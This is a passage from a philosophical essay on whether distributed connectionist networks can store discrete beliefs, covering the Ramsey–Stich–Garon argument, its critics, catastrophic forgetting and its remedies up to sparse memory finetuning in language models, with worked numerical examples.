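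These comparisons work better against the Churchlands than against Ramsey and colleagues. Classical and molecular genetics are compatible even if neither reduces to the other. But Ramsey and colleagues alleged an outright conflict in 1990, and two theories that contradict each other about the same events cannot both be true, however useful each may be. Forster and Saidel therefore need the counterexample, or some other answer to the alleged conflict, before they can call the theories complementary.

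Saidel's doctoral dissertation, *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism* (1993), makes the stronger claim that anyone who accepts that beliefs and desires exist has a reason to prefer connectionism. He first rejects the existing arguments for eliminating mental states, then argues from evolution that science should recognise states with the kind of content that folk psychology describes. He goes on to argue that the behaviour that beliefs and desires properly explain is the behaviour of a learner, and that connectionist models capture this kind of learning better than classical models, which manipulate symbols.

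The connection between belief and learning is plausible. A moth keeps circling a lamp whatever comes of it, and saying that it has beliefs about lamps explains little. A rat that has learned which lever delivers food, and stops pressing it when the food stops, is a better candidate for having beliefs. The step from learning to connectionism was more open to dispute in 1993. According to Chalmers's summary, Brian McLaughlin and Warfield argued in 1994 that symbolic systems such as decision trees are as good as connectionist networks at learning and recognising patterns. Deep networks have since done much better than decision trees at recognising images and handling language, which supports Saidel's view, although a method can learn well without learning as people do.

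Saidel starts from the existence of beliefs, as Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to do, but he supports connectionism. If the networks that learn best turn out to be the kind described in 1990, he can hold this position only if such networks are compatible with the existence of beliefs.

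## Ramsey's reply that the network is discrete or distributed but not both

Ramsey's reply appeared directly after Forster and Saidel's paper in the 1994 volume of *Philosophical Psychology*. He calls their model intriguing but raises several difficulties. His main criticism is that nothing in it is both truly distributed and able to act separately.

If Ramsey is right, the counterexample fails even if every number in it is correct. The principle is about representations that share their units and connections, so an exception has to be a single representation that both shares them and acts alone. A network could have some representations that share storage and others that act alone without having any that do both. But even if Ramsey's reply succeeds, it only removes one exception to the principle and gives no reason to believe that shared storage makes propositions act together.

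### What "distributed" can mean

Ramsey cites the philosopher Timothy van Gelder's 1991 survey of how connectionists use the word "distributed". LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes three of the senses van Gelder discussed.

In the weakest sense, a representation is distributed if it is extended, meaning that it uses many units. This is enough to make a network resistant to damage, since losing one unit out of many does little harm. But an extended representation need not share its units with anything else.

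In coarse coding, each unit responds to a wide range of things, the ranges overlap, and the units together identify a thing more precisely than any one of them could. Several phone masts with broad, overlapping coverage can locate a phone in the same way.

The strongest sense of "distributed", and the one van Gelder preferred, is superposition, in which the same resources represent several items. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he describes a single point in the space of possible representations as standing for many contents. In the four-weight illustration, the point (.375, .125, .375, .125) stores two items. Van Gelder was less certain in a later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, where he allowed that the essence of distribution may be some other property.

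Many people still use one word for several of these ideas. Slides from a University of Toronto course define distributed representation as a many-to-many relation, which combines extension with sharing. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a combination of meaningful features represents a thing. Network A uses composition in its input layer, where half of the code represents the animal and the other half the feature, and superposition in its weights.

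Ramsey's criticism is interesting only if "distributed" means superposed. Forster and Saidel could easily build a network whose items are merely extended and act separately, but it would not threaten the principle. Van Gelder also pointed out that superposition comes in degrees, and that how much of it we find depends on what we count as a resource, which matters a great deal here.

### A network that is discrete but localist

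A network with one hidden unit per proposition illustrates Ramsey's first complaint. It has ten hidden units, one for each true statement that Network A learned. Each unit has a weight of 1 from every input that is on in its statement's code and −1 from every other input. If the code has eight inputs on, the unit has a threshold of 7.5, so that only an exact match activates it. The network outputs "true" whenever any hidden unit is active.

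This network classifies all sixteen statements correctly. At most one hidden unit is active at a time, and removing a unit makes the network reject one true statement and changes nothing else. Each proposition is extended, since its unit has sixteen incoming weights, but no other proposition uses those weights, so the network is localist. It also classifies "Cats have legs" as false, which Network A got right without being trained on that statement.

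Some evidence suggests that trained networks also owe their discreteness to localist storage. In 1994 the psychologist Martha Farah described three networks in which local damage caused specific deficits, like those of some patients with brain injuries. She concluded that a specific deficit does not show that the lost function had its own location. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone objected in 2005 that she had only assumed that her networks were distributed throughout. According to LibreTexts, they trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, assessed how local each unit's function was, and then removed the units one at a time. Removing units with more local functions caused more severe and more specific deficits.

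This result gives Ramsey only limited support, because removing a hidden unit can reveal what that unit does but is a poor way to find an item spread over all the weights. Deleting such an item would mean subtracting its contribution from every weight.

### Shared weights and separate items

The four-weight illustration seems to be both discrete and distributed. Both items use every weight, yet item 2 doesn't affect the response to probe 1. Ramsey could answer with van Gelder's point about resources.

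One can describe the same network with two other numbers. Let A be a quarter of the sum of the weights, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄, and let B be a quarter of w₁ − w₂ + w₃ − w₄. For the stored weights, A is .25 and B is .125. The response to probe 1 is 4A, which is 1, and the response to probe 2 is 4B, which is .5. Item 1 therefore depends only on A, and item 2 only on B. If A and B are the resources, the network is localist. A defender of Ramsey could say that A and B are discrete but not shared, while the weights are shared but not discrete.

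The trouble with this defence is that it would make Ramsey's criticism true by definition. Whenever a critic found a discrete item in a network, Ramsey could introduce a new quantity that measures only that item and declare the network localist, so no network could be both distributed and discrete. Hinton's remark about inventing a language in which a network has local representations applies here as well.

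To avoid this, he has to limit what counts as a resource. The 1990 definition suggests a limit, since it says that nobody can isolate a proposition "within the nodes, connection strengths and biases" of a widely distributed network. If this means that no set of weights or units belongs to one proposition, the illustration qualifies as distributed, because A is not a weight and is spread evenly over all four. If it means that nobody can isolate the proposition by any method, the illustration doesn't qualify, but then "widely distributed" already implies "not discrete". The first reading leaves something to debate, and on that reading the illustration is both discrete and distributed.

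### Whether a component of a sum can cause anything

Ramsey's side has a better argument, which is about causation. A weight of .375 is one number, not a .25 and a .125 stored separately, and the signal passing through it depends only on the total. Dividing the weights into items might therefore be only a convenient way to describe them.

A second network makes the worry sharper. Start again with four weights of 0 and the same learning rule and learning rate, but teach the network these four items instead:

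| Probe | Correct response |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | .75 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | .75 |
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | .25 |
| (1, −1, −1, −1) | −.25 |

The weights come out as (.375, .125, .375, .125), the same as before. The two networks are therefore identical and will respond to every input in the same way, though one has learned two items and the other four. Both divisions also satisfy the requirement that an item never respond to an input unrelated to its probe. We can use that requirement to divide the weights only once we know what the items are, so we can't use it to identify them.

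Both networks output 1 when given the input (1, 1, 1, 1). In the first network, the whole answer comes from item 1. The second network was not trained on this input, and its four items contribute .375, .375, .125 and .125. If we count items by what each network learned, the first has recalled one item and the second has combined four, even though exactly the same process has happened inside both.

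This is awkward for anyone who hopes to say definitely which belief was causally active, as Stich's principle of individual efficacy requires. Most people would expect a detective who remembered a conclusion and one who worked it out to differ in what went on in their heads, but the two networks differ only in their pasts.

A defender of separate items can reply that we often treat the components of a sum as causes. When a soprano and a tenor sing together, the air pressure at a wine glass has a single value at each moment. Yet the glass may ring in response to the soprano's note and hardly at all to the tenor's, much as probe 1 draws on item 1 alone. We treat the soprano's voice as a cause of the ringing, not only as a way of describing the air. But the singers are still there while the glass rings, whereas the training that distinguished the items is over.

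If people ask the network the questions encoded by (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the four probes in the table never occur, that use also gives us good reason to prefer the division into two items. Many philosophers already accept that what a belief is about depends partly on things outside the head, but it is harder to accept that the causes of a conclusion depend on which other questions people tend to ask.

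A more promising answer is to look for parts of the system that pick out one component. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* gives a general method for representing structures this way. The method solves a problem described in the University of Toronto slides for a network with separate neurons for colours and shapes. If the network represents a yellow triangle and a blue circle by activating all four neurons together, nothing records which colour goes with which shape.

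Smolensky's method gives each role in a structure its own pattern and combines it with the pattern of whatever fills the role. Suppose the pattern for dogs is (1, 2) and the pattern for cats is (3, 1), while the chaser role has the pattern (1, 1) and the chased role has (1, −1). Multiplying each number in an animal's pattern by each number in its role's pattern gives (1, 1, 2, 2) for dogs as chaser and (3, −3, 1, −1) for cats as chased. Their sum, (4, −2, 3, 1), represents dogs chasing cats.

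To find the chaser, the system multiplies each successive pair of numbers by the role (1, 1), adds the results and halves the sum. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the pattern for dogs. The same steps with the role (1, −1) give (3, 1), the pattern for cats.

If these two operations are built into the system, its machinery determines how to divide the sum, so an observer does not have to choose. At least some symbolic structure can therefore survive in a sum, which also counts against the claim in van Gelder's dissertation that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones as cognitive scientists usually define them.

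A component of a sum can be a cause in a reasonable sense if something in the system responds to it separately. The four-weight network has only an output unit that adds everything up, so it is weak evidence for separate causes. It is still an exception to the narrow principle, because on either division some items are idle when the network responds to another item's probe. The identical networks better support the 1990 paper's statement that it makes no sense to ask which proposition was active, because their weights and input do not settle the question.

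### Similar questions with opposite answers

The illustration also favors Forster and Saidel because its two probes are unrelated. Suppose a network of the same design has to output 1 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 for (1, 1, 1, −1), which differ only in the last place. Learning the second answer now disturbs the first, so training has to go back and forth between them. The weights eventually settle at (0, 0, 0, 1), which means the network has learned to ignore the three inputs that the probes share.

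One can still separate the items, because the stored weights are the sum of the components (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2) and (−1/6, −1/6, −1/6, 1/2), and each component contributes nothing to the other item's probe. But a network that had learned only the first item would have stored it as (.25, .25, .25, .25), so learning the second item changed the record of the first.

Network A is more like this case than like the original illustration. "Dogs have fins" is false and "Dogs have fur" is true, yet all six input units that are on for the first are also on for the second. The network therefore had to learn to give opposite answers to similar inputs. This gives some support to Ramsey's complaint that the distributed features are not really discrete, since we would naturally expect a discrete belief to stay the same when its owner learns something else.

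However, the complaint is not decisive. A computer may move a stored sentence to a different place in memory when someone adds another, but the moved sentence is still the same sentence. Functional discreteness depends on whether an item can be added or removed, and can act or stay idle, independently of other items. A record that changes its form might still meet this condition.

Items can also be useful without being perfectly separable. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) describes models that superpose large sets of symbols and retrieve them individually, though crosstalk limits their accuracy. An item in such a model may be nearly but not completely idle, so a defender of separate beliefs would have to accept that discreteness comes in degrees.

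### Whether believers form a kind

Ramsey was more willing to agree with his critics about projectability. A predicate is projectable if the cases we have observed support expectations about new ones. Both papers cite the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the predicate "grue" to show that not every predicate is projectable. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds examined later to be blue.

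Ramsey and colleagues called the networks that store the information that dogs have fur "a chaotically disjunctive set", with no projectable feature in common. Forster and Saidel challenged this claim. In his reply, Ramsey says he is more inclined to agree with them on this point, and he explains what he and his co-authors should have said instead.

He was right to revise it. A predicate can be projectable even if the things it applies to have little in common inside. Pendulum clocks and quartz watches work differently, but if we set a working one of each to the same time, we can expect them to agree an hour later. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a contrasting example in 1992. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we cannot predict how one will behave from tests on samples of the other. The inner differences matter for jade because they affect the properties we want to predict.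 Networks A and B differ in their weights, but both classify the sixteen statements correctly, so those differences do not matter for predicting these answers.

In simple networks, one can name the inner feature that the members of the class share. Any network of the four-weight design that answers 1 to (1, 1, 1, 1) has weights that add up to 1, whatever else it has stored, so the class is not chaotic. For a network with hidden units, the corresponding condition is a much longer formula.

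But this feature supports fewer predictions than a belief does. If we know only that the weights add up to 1, we can predict one answer. If we know that someone believes dogs have fur, we can also predict some of what she will conclude when she learns other things. A revised claim could reasonably rely on this difference.

The concession does not affect the argument about causation, but it weakens the case for eliminativism. If the original claim about projectability had been right, Forster and Saidel would still have faced a problem even if they had found separate, active items in every network. An item in one network might have had nothing relevant in common with the corresponding item in another, and then there would have been no general state of believing that dogs have fur.

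### Later versions of the dispute

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Skokowski accepted that connectionist theories are radical but argued that neural networks do represent, and that they may even give us a better working notion of belief. He built on a 1994 idea of Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, who located representation in the activations of hidden units. Skokowski objected that their account left open which proposition a given pattern expresses, so he included the activations of the input units in the belief state as well.

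This handles Ramsey's dilemma fairly well for active states. The pattern for "Dogs have fur" is spread over hidden units that the other patterns also use, but the network has only one such pattern at a time. Including the input also helps settle what the state is about, which the four weights could not do for the identical networks. None of this helps much with stored beliefs, since the state still disappears when the input is removed.

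In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey writes that his 2007 book, *Representation Reconsidered*, goes further than the 1990 argument, arguing that connectionist models of this sort do not invoke inner representations at all. He also describes Forster and Saidel as suggesting that "highly sophisticated forms of analysis" can pick out causally relevant pieces of stored information, but he does not repeat his objection to them there.

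Tonneau (2011) explains the reason for the stronger view in *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of the book. Ramsey distinguishes several things that cognitive scientists call representations, and accepts only the structured kind that the computational theory of mind assumes. The others are closer to receptors or causal go-betweens. The metal strip in an old thermostat, for example, bends as the room warms and switches off the heating, but one can explain how it works without saying that it represents anything.

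On this view, showing that a component of the weights acts separately would not show that it represents anything, because it might be only an intermediate cause. The dilemma would then matter less, since the network would contain no representations to be discrete or distributed. This is a serious challenge to the four-weight illustration, whose items are patterns of numbers with no assigned meaning. It is less clear that the challenge succeeds against a system like Smolensky's, in which the parts of a pattern stand for who chased whom and the system can use them to answer questions about the chase.

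One critic argues that Ramsey's distinction between receptors and structured representations disappears once we spell out properly what each is. If so, Ramsey cannot rule out the items in a network merely by calling them receptors, and he still needs the 1994 argument to show that they do not act separately.

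## Adding or deleting one proposition at a time

Functional discreteness also requires that propositions can be added or deleted one at a time. Henry, for example, forgot only where the car keys were, and when someone tells him, he learns that one fact. The dispute so far has mostly been about whether one stored proposition can act while another stays idle. Ramsey and colleagues did not test separate addition or deletion with Networks A and B, because they trained Network B on all seventeen propositions together and never tried teaching Network A the seventeenth alone.

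A network can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The four-weight network learned its two items one after the other, and learning the second left the response to the first probe at 1. Yet for the input (1, 1, 1, −1), its weights did not determine how much each item contributed. Conversely, suppose a modeller wiped a network and retrained it on the whole list each time a statement was added, and training always happened to give each true statement its own hidden unit. Each statement could then act alone, even though the network had learned them all together.

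The philosopher Robert Cummins and four colleagues discuss separate acquisition in *Atomistic learning in non-modular systems* (2005). They define atomistic learning as learning that requires training only on the new item, and they think it is common in people and most other animals. Their definition allows the learner to infer immediate consequences without further training, as in Henry's case.

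### How a new item damages old ones

Suppose the four-weight network has learned only item 1, so that each weight is .25 and it answers 1 to (1, 1, 1, 1). We now teach it the opposite answer, −1, to the similar probe (1, 1, 1, −1), this time without retraining it on item 1. At first it answers .5, an error of −1.5. With a learning rate of .25, the simple learning rule changes the weights to (−.125, −.125, −.125, .625). After this one step, the network answers the new probe exactly right, but its answer to item 1's probe has fallen from 1 to .25.

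For a network of this design, the damage follows a formula:

change in old response = learning rate × error on the new item × overlap of the two probes.

The overlap is the sum of the probes' place-by-place products, which is 2 here, so the change is .25 × (−1.5) × 2 = −.75. The old answer doesn't change if the overlap is 0 or if the network already gets the new item right. The worst case is a new item that resembles an old one but needs a very different answer. The psychologist James McClelland likewise links the problem to rapid learning of information that conflicts with what a network has already learned. Keys in a refrigerator are an example, since most of what Henry knows about keys suggests they are somewhere else.

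When two probes overlap, learning one can harm the response to the other, but the same overlap makes generalisation possible. Without overlap, learning one has no effect on the response to the other. Network A could classify "Cats have legs" correctly only because that statement shares weights with the statements it had learned.

In larger networks the damage can be so sudden and complete that researchers call it catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a network that learned arithmetic. *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (Murre, 1992) describes the network, which had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a problem had twelve input units, three of them on at a time, and the remaining four input units encoded the operation. Neighbouring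 digits had overlapping codes, such as 001110000000 for two and 000111000000 for three.

The network had no trouble learning all the sums when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together. They then tried teaching them in blocks. The network first learned the 17 sums that add one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, and then trained only on sums that add two. According to Murre, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after a single run through the twos, and to 30% after two runs. The psychologist Robert French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, gives the later figures. Accuracy was down to 20% within five runs and 1% after five more, and by the fifteenth run the network got none of the ones right. (French counts 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 among the twos, while Murre says that McCloskey and Cohen left them out. Murre's version makes better sense of the final zero,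 because the network would hardly have lost sums it was still practising.)

McCloskey and Cohen also simulated a 1959 experiment on human memory. People had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually, but the network forgot it abruptly. A network can in principle keep both lists if its input also indicates which list is in use, as it does in a teaching version of the task on pkg.go.dev.

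A network can give a wrong answer while its weights still hold some record of the old item. When Mark Seidenberg and Phil Hetherington repeated the arithmetic experiment in 1989, the network relearned the ones faster than it learned a new set of sums, so some record of the ones had evidently survived. According to French's review, later researchers found cases where forgetting was more complete.

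Catastrophic forgetting may not be unique to artificial networks. The review describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as if learning the 8-second interval had erased it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. This result is about timing, so it tells us little about beliefs, but it makes me less confident that most animals learn atomistically.

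A larger network does not necessarily remember earlier patterns better. Murre taught ten random patterns, one at a time, to a network with five hidden units. By the end, it reproduced them worse than an untrained network would have. Using 20 hidden units made recall slightly worse. His explanation is that about half the hidden units are active for any pattern, so patterns learned at different times almost always share some active units, and if they share just two, learning the newer pattern can nearly erase the older one.

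### Keeping items apart

If overlap causes the damage, an obvious remedy is to reduce it. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, measured the overlap between two hidden-layer activation patterns by taking the smaller activation at each unit and averaging the results. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

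French's method, activation sharpening, makes the most active hidden units slightly more active and the others slightly less. With a sharpening factor of 0.2, each unit chosen for sharpening moves a fifth of the way towards 1, and every other unit moves a fifth of the way towards 0. Sharpening the two most active units in Network A's pattern for "Dogs have fur" would change (.21, .75, .73, .12) to about (.17, .80, .78, .10). The training program treats the difference between the original and sharpened activations as an error, adjusts the weights below the hidden layer to reduce it, and then runs ordinary backpropagation. After many rounds, each item mainly uses a few hidden units, and the weights attached to the less active units change little when the network learns it. French calls the result a semi-distributed representation.

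French tested the method on a network with eight hidden units, which learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. An ordinary network needed an average of 330 training cycles to relearn one of the original eleven. This fell to 81 cycles with one unit sharpened and 53 with two, but rose to 175 with three, and with four or more the benefit disappeared. He measured relearning because the network did very badly when he first tested it on the old association. Sharpening therefore made a lost answer easier to recover, but this falls short of what Henry does when he learns where his keys are and keeps everything else he knew.

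French tentatively suggests sharpening just enough units to give every input its own combination. Sharpening one unit out of eight gives only eight combinations, too few for twelve associations, while sharpening two gives 28, which fits his best result. By this measure, Network A is too small for the remedy, because its four hidden units give at most six combinations for its sixteen statements, however many are sharpened. Some statements would have to share a combination, and the network could then hardly gain or lose them separately.

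French expected sharpening to reduce a network's ability to generalise, because he saw a trade-off between generalising and avoiding catastrophic forgetting. At one extreme, a look-up table never forgets catastrophically but cannot generalise at all, while at the other, a fully distributed network generalises well but forgets catastrophically.

Modular networks are even closer to look-up tables. One, called CALM, finds units not yet committed to anything and assigns new input to them. In another, ALCOVE, each hidden unit responds only to inputs close to its own position, so learning about distant inputs changes its weights very little. French's review notes that if these regions are narrow enough, ALCOVE becomes in effect a localist network. Such a network can gain one item at a time, but Ramsey and colleagues never denied this, so offering one as a reply concedes nearly all of their argument.

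Sparse Distributed Memory, a model the computer scientist Pentti Kanerva published in 1988, typically has a million locations, each with 1,000 counters. To store a string of 1,000 ones and zeros, the system selects the roughly 1,000 locations whose addresses are close enough to the string's address. At each location, it raises the counters that correspond to ones and lowers those that correspond to zeros. Reversing these changes removes exactly that string's contribution, but this requires knowing the string and its address. The stored strings are superposed, so with 50,000 in memory, each location helps to store 50 of them on average.

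So a memory can spread each item over many places, use each place for many items, and still gain or lose a single item without retraining. This works because each string uses only 0.1% of the locations, which keeps the overlap between most strings small. As the number of strings approaches 100,000, new strings begin to damage old ones and are not stored properly themselves. Ramsey's side could also object that Kanerva's model is not, strictly speaking, a connectionist network, though French's review notes that it is mathematically equivalent to a well-known kind, the Hopfield network.

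The conflict between distribution and separation may also be milder than French first thought. He later introduced a technique in which a second network learns a prototype for each correct output. Training pushes the hidden pattern for a new item towards its prototype and away from the previous item's pattern. According to the workshop report *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, the resulting patterns were both distributed and well separated, and forgetting fell significantly.

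In the same report, Hetherington presented another approach, training the network beforehand on many items of the same type. If a domain is regular, the network learns its regularities first, and later items mostly fit what it has already learned. In the formula, the overlap remains but the error is small. French's review reports that forgetting disappeared in such cases. This remedy keeps the representations distributed and does not repeat the old items, but it can do little for exceptions. For example, general knowledge about keys would not help Henry's network predict the refrigerator.

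### Rehearsing what the network already knows

Another method, rehearsal, leaves the overlap alone and keeps correcting the damage by mixing old items with the new one during training. Murre found that repeating three or four randomly chosen old patterns alongside each new one greatly reduced forgetting. But rehearsal needs a separate record of the old items, and if the network relies on a list of sentences to keep its knowledge, the list may be the real memory.

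In 1995 Anthony Robins found a method that doesn't need the list of original items. Before any new training, the modeller feeds random inputs to the network and records its outputs. Each input-output pair is called a pseudo-pattern. The modeller then trains the network on the new item and the pseudo-patterns together, so that it learns the new answer but still responds to other inputs roughly as before. Rehearsing the original items works better, but pseudo-patterns reduce forgetting substantially.

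To teach Network A that fish have eggs, for example, one would record its responses to a few hundred random strings of sixteen ones and zeros and mix these with the new statement. Only 21 of the 65,536 possible strings encode statements about the network's three animals and seven features, so nearly all of these pseudo-patterns would be meaningless. Together, though, they would give a rough picture of how the network responds to inputs in general.

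In 1997, French built this into a system with two networks, as did Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset independently. One network learns new material, the other stores long-term memories, and they exchange information as pseudo-patterns. McClelland and two colleagues had proposed a similar division in the brain, in which the hippocampus learns quickly and then gradually trains the neocortex.

Cummins and colleagues consider pseudo-patterns the most promising remedy so far. They argue that atomistic learning is a problem for any network in which every weight can change each time it learns. The four-weight network shows that such a network can sometimes learn atomistically, since learning item 2 changed every weight and did no harm. But that network has room for only four non-overlapping probes and cannot generalise from one to another. Their argument seems right to me for more useful networks.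 They conclude that learning with pseudo-patterns is not strictly atomistic and only looks so "from the outside", because the network trains on much besides the new item.

The resemblance may be incomplete even from the outside. Cummins and colleagues point out that pseudo-patterns preserve responses to meaningless inputs as faithfully as they preserve genuine knowledge. They expect some of these responses to affect responses to similar, meaningful inputs, producing errors that nobody taught the network and that persist until something overwrites them.

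I don't think a network's failure to learn atomistically shows that it has no discrete beliefs. The common-sense view requires that Henry can gain one belief and keep the others, whether or not his brain rehearses the others while he sleeps. If pseudo-patterns worked perfectly, his answers would meet this requirement. But pseudo-patterns preserve only responses. All the weights may have changed, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that an inner state corresponding to an old belief has survived. Propositional modularity requires such a state, so rehearsal leaves that part of the dispute open.

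To delete "Dogs have fur" from Network A, a modeller could use pseudo-patterns while training it to answer "false" to that proposition, but someone who forgets that dogs have fur does not thereby start believing that they lack it. A better target would be an output near .5, which Ramsey and colleagues counted as neither true nor false in their training.

### The same remedies in language models

Catastrophic interference still affects today's much larger networks. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) compares three ways of teaching new facts to a trained language model. The researchers measured forgetting by scoring how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The score fell by 89% when they let all the weights change, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of additional weights and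 leaves the original ones unchanged.

The third method uses a memory layer, which is a large table of slots. Each input activates only a few of them. The researchers changed only the slots that a new fact activated heavily relative to the model's original training data. The model learned as much as with the other two methods, and its score fell by only 11%. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) adds such layers to an existing model with about half a billion weights and reports that the model learned new facts with minimal forgetting. This version gives priority to surprising words when choosing which slots to change.

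This is close to French's 1991 remedy, and it deliberately uses the kind of separation that arose by accident when the coding of "Fish have eggs" left eight weights to that statement alone. Memory slots are less exclusive than those eight weights, which may be why some forgetting remains. But the more exclusively a fact uses its own slots, the less its storage resembles the widely distributed kind that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind.

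## What a network with four hidden units can show

Network A has 68 weights, far fewer than a language model with half a billion. Critics soon doubted that anything like Network A could be a serious model of human memory, and one may also doubt that such a small network can support conclusions about neural networks in general. The bluntest form of this small-network objection is that Networks A and B are toys. Some critics add that such networks would never hold thousands of propositions, or that a single pass through a network involves no steps of inference. One can also object that the task was special, because a network could do it without storing any of the propositions separately.

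### Toys, illustrations and samples

Ramsey and colleagues agree that the networks are toys, and say they built them only to illustrate their three conditions. An illustration can be small. A teacher proving that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees can draw one triangle of any size, because the proof uses only properties that every triangle has. If sharing weights were enough to make stored propositions act together, it would be enough in a network of any size, and the 1990 argument would be as general as the teacher's proof.

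But the two items in the four-weight illustration share every weight, yet one makes no difference to the response to the other's probe, so sharing weights is not enough. Without the general principle, Network A has to serve as a sample of what ordinary training produces, and a sample can mislead if it is too small or too unusual. Calling Network A an illustration therefore doesn't answer worries about its size.

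In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, the philosopher István Berkeley cites a 1978 argument by Daniel Dennett that unrealistic models can still reveal general principles governing minds. But for Network A to do this, someone has to work out which of its features come from distributed storage and which come from its size, architecture or sixteen statements.

### Thousands of propositions

Ramsey and colleagues attribute the complaint about scale to Dennett, among others. These critics grant that a network can learn fifteen or twenty propositions, but deny that anyone could train one to recognise a few thousand, let alone a few hundred thousand. This was a reasonable guess in 1990, but it is clearly wrong about networks trained by backpropagation in general, because language models now answer questions about far more facts than that. Language models have many layers and read ordinary text instead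 of sixteen-digit codes, so their success doesn't show that a larger Network A would have worked. But it removes the main reason for thinking that small adjustments to shared weights could never store large amounts of knowledge.

Networks do scale, so the conditional needs support that also holds for large networks. If they had failed to scale, the models would have been wrong about human memory, and Ramsey and colleagues could have claimed to win by default.

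Size matters differently in Dennett's own account of belief. As Stich presents it in his 1994 review, something is a believer, whatever is inside it, if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. Network A only turns a string of sixteen digits into a number, so attributing beliefs to it would help us predict little that we couldn't look up in a short table of answers. A much larger network might count as a believer even if it stored its information in the same way.

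On this account, nothing about a network's weights could be evidence that it lacks beliefs. Stich acknowledged in 1991 that people who accept such an account can reject the first premise of the eliminativist argument. They do not need to object that the networks are too small. However, many philosophers find the account too generous, because it seems to imply that a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table has beliefs.

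### A single pass

Clouseau recalls something and then draws a conclusion from it. Network A has no separate steps for recall and inference. It takes a statement as input, passes signals through its hidden units once, and outputs a number. That alone may be why it is unclear which belief the network used. If so, the 1990 paper attributes a limitation of single-pass networks to distributed storage.

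This complaint is only partly right. Common sense distinguishes active from idle beliefs even when there is just one step. Someone who answers "Do dogs have fur?" from memory uses her belief about dogs and fur, while her belief that fish have scales stays idle. But the missing steps matter a great deal in the Clouseau example. Ramsey and colleagues point out that when Clouseau says the butler did it, he may have just inferred it or may be reporting a belief he inferred some time ago. Reporting an old conclusion takes fewer steps than reaching a new one, so a network limited to one step cannot reproduce the difference, however it stores information.

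Suppose instead that Clouseau's memory is a distributed network, but that the rest of his mind can question it and retain the answers. He asks whether the morning train is running, gets the answer "no", combines this with the butler's story and concludes that the butler is lying. He never asks about the hotel. The weights that store information about the hotel may well have carried signals while the network answered the question about the train, but no information about the hotel reached the inference about the butler. An observer who recorded Clouseau's questions could say which belief he used. Stich's point about spare beliefs doesn't affect this method, which depends on what Clouseau asked, not on what he would have asked otherwise.

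Ramsey and colleagues could reply that this only distinguishes one question from another and leaves the stored beliefs as inseparable as before. Egan sees no reason to explain stored and active beliefs in the same way. She suggests that a network's connection strengths and learning history may explain its stored beliefs, and the current activations of its hidden units the beliefs active in a particular episode. This could satisfy the principle of individual efficacy, which concerns particular episodes, but not anyone who insists, as Ramsey and colleagues do, that the enduring state must itself be active on some occasions and idle on others.

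Their three conditions do not require a network to work in a single pass, so the argument also covers networks that work in stages. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, describes systems in which each input unit stands for a hypothesis about some feature and each connection for a constraint between hypotheses. Activation keeps changing until the system settles into the state that best satisfies the constraints. Jeffrey Elman built a network that reads words one at a time and predicts the next one, using extra units that record how the hidden units responded earlier. Network A is a poor sample of the networks the argument covers, since they include systems like these.

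But extra stages do not guarantee separate beliefs. According to Stich's review, context is so much a part of the representations in Elman's network that a word is represented differently each time it occurs. Elman also found that introducing harder cases gradually let networks learn problems they could not learn when simple and complex cases were mixed from the start. The result of training one network once is therefore weak evidence about what networks of its kind can do.

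### A task that one rule can solve

The following derivation is my own. All sixteen of Network A's answers follow one rule. A statement is true if the animal and the feature belong to the same class, mammal or fish. Dogs and cats are mammals. Fur, paws, legs and fleas go with mammals, and scales, fins and gills go with fish.

No network without hidden units can learn this, and four of the statements are enough to prove it. In such a network, a statement's score is the output unit's bias, b, plus the weights from the input units that are on. Let D, F, L and S be the sums of the weights for the codes for dogs, fish, legs and scales.

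| Statement | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have legs | true | b + D + L |
| Fish have scales | true | b + F + S |
| Fish have legs | false | b + F + L |
| Dogs have scales | false | b + D + S |

The scores of the two true statements add up to 2b + D + F + L + S, and so do the scores of the two false ones. To meet the training standard, each true statement would need to score above about 2.2 and each false one below about −2.2. The same sum would then have to be both above about 4.4 and below about −4.4, which is impossible.

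Hidden units solve the problem by combining information about the animal with information about the feature, and two are enough. In one solution, both have a weight of 1 from input units 3 and 4, which are on only for fish, and a weight of ½ from input units 11 to 16, which encode the feature. All their other incoming weights are 0, so the two units always receive the same total input as each other.

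| Kind of statement | Total | Correct answer |
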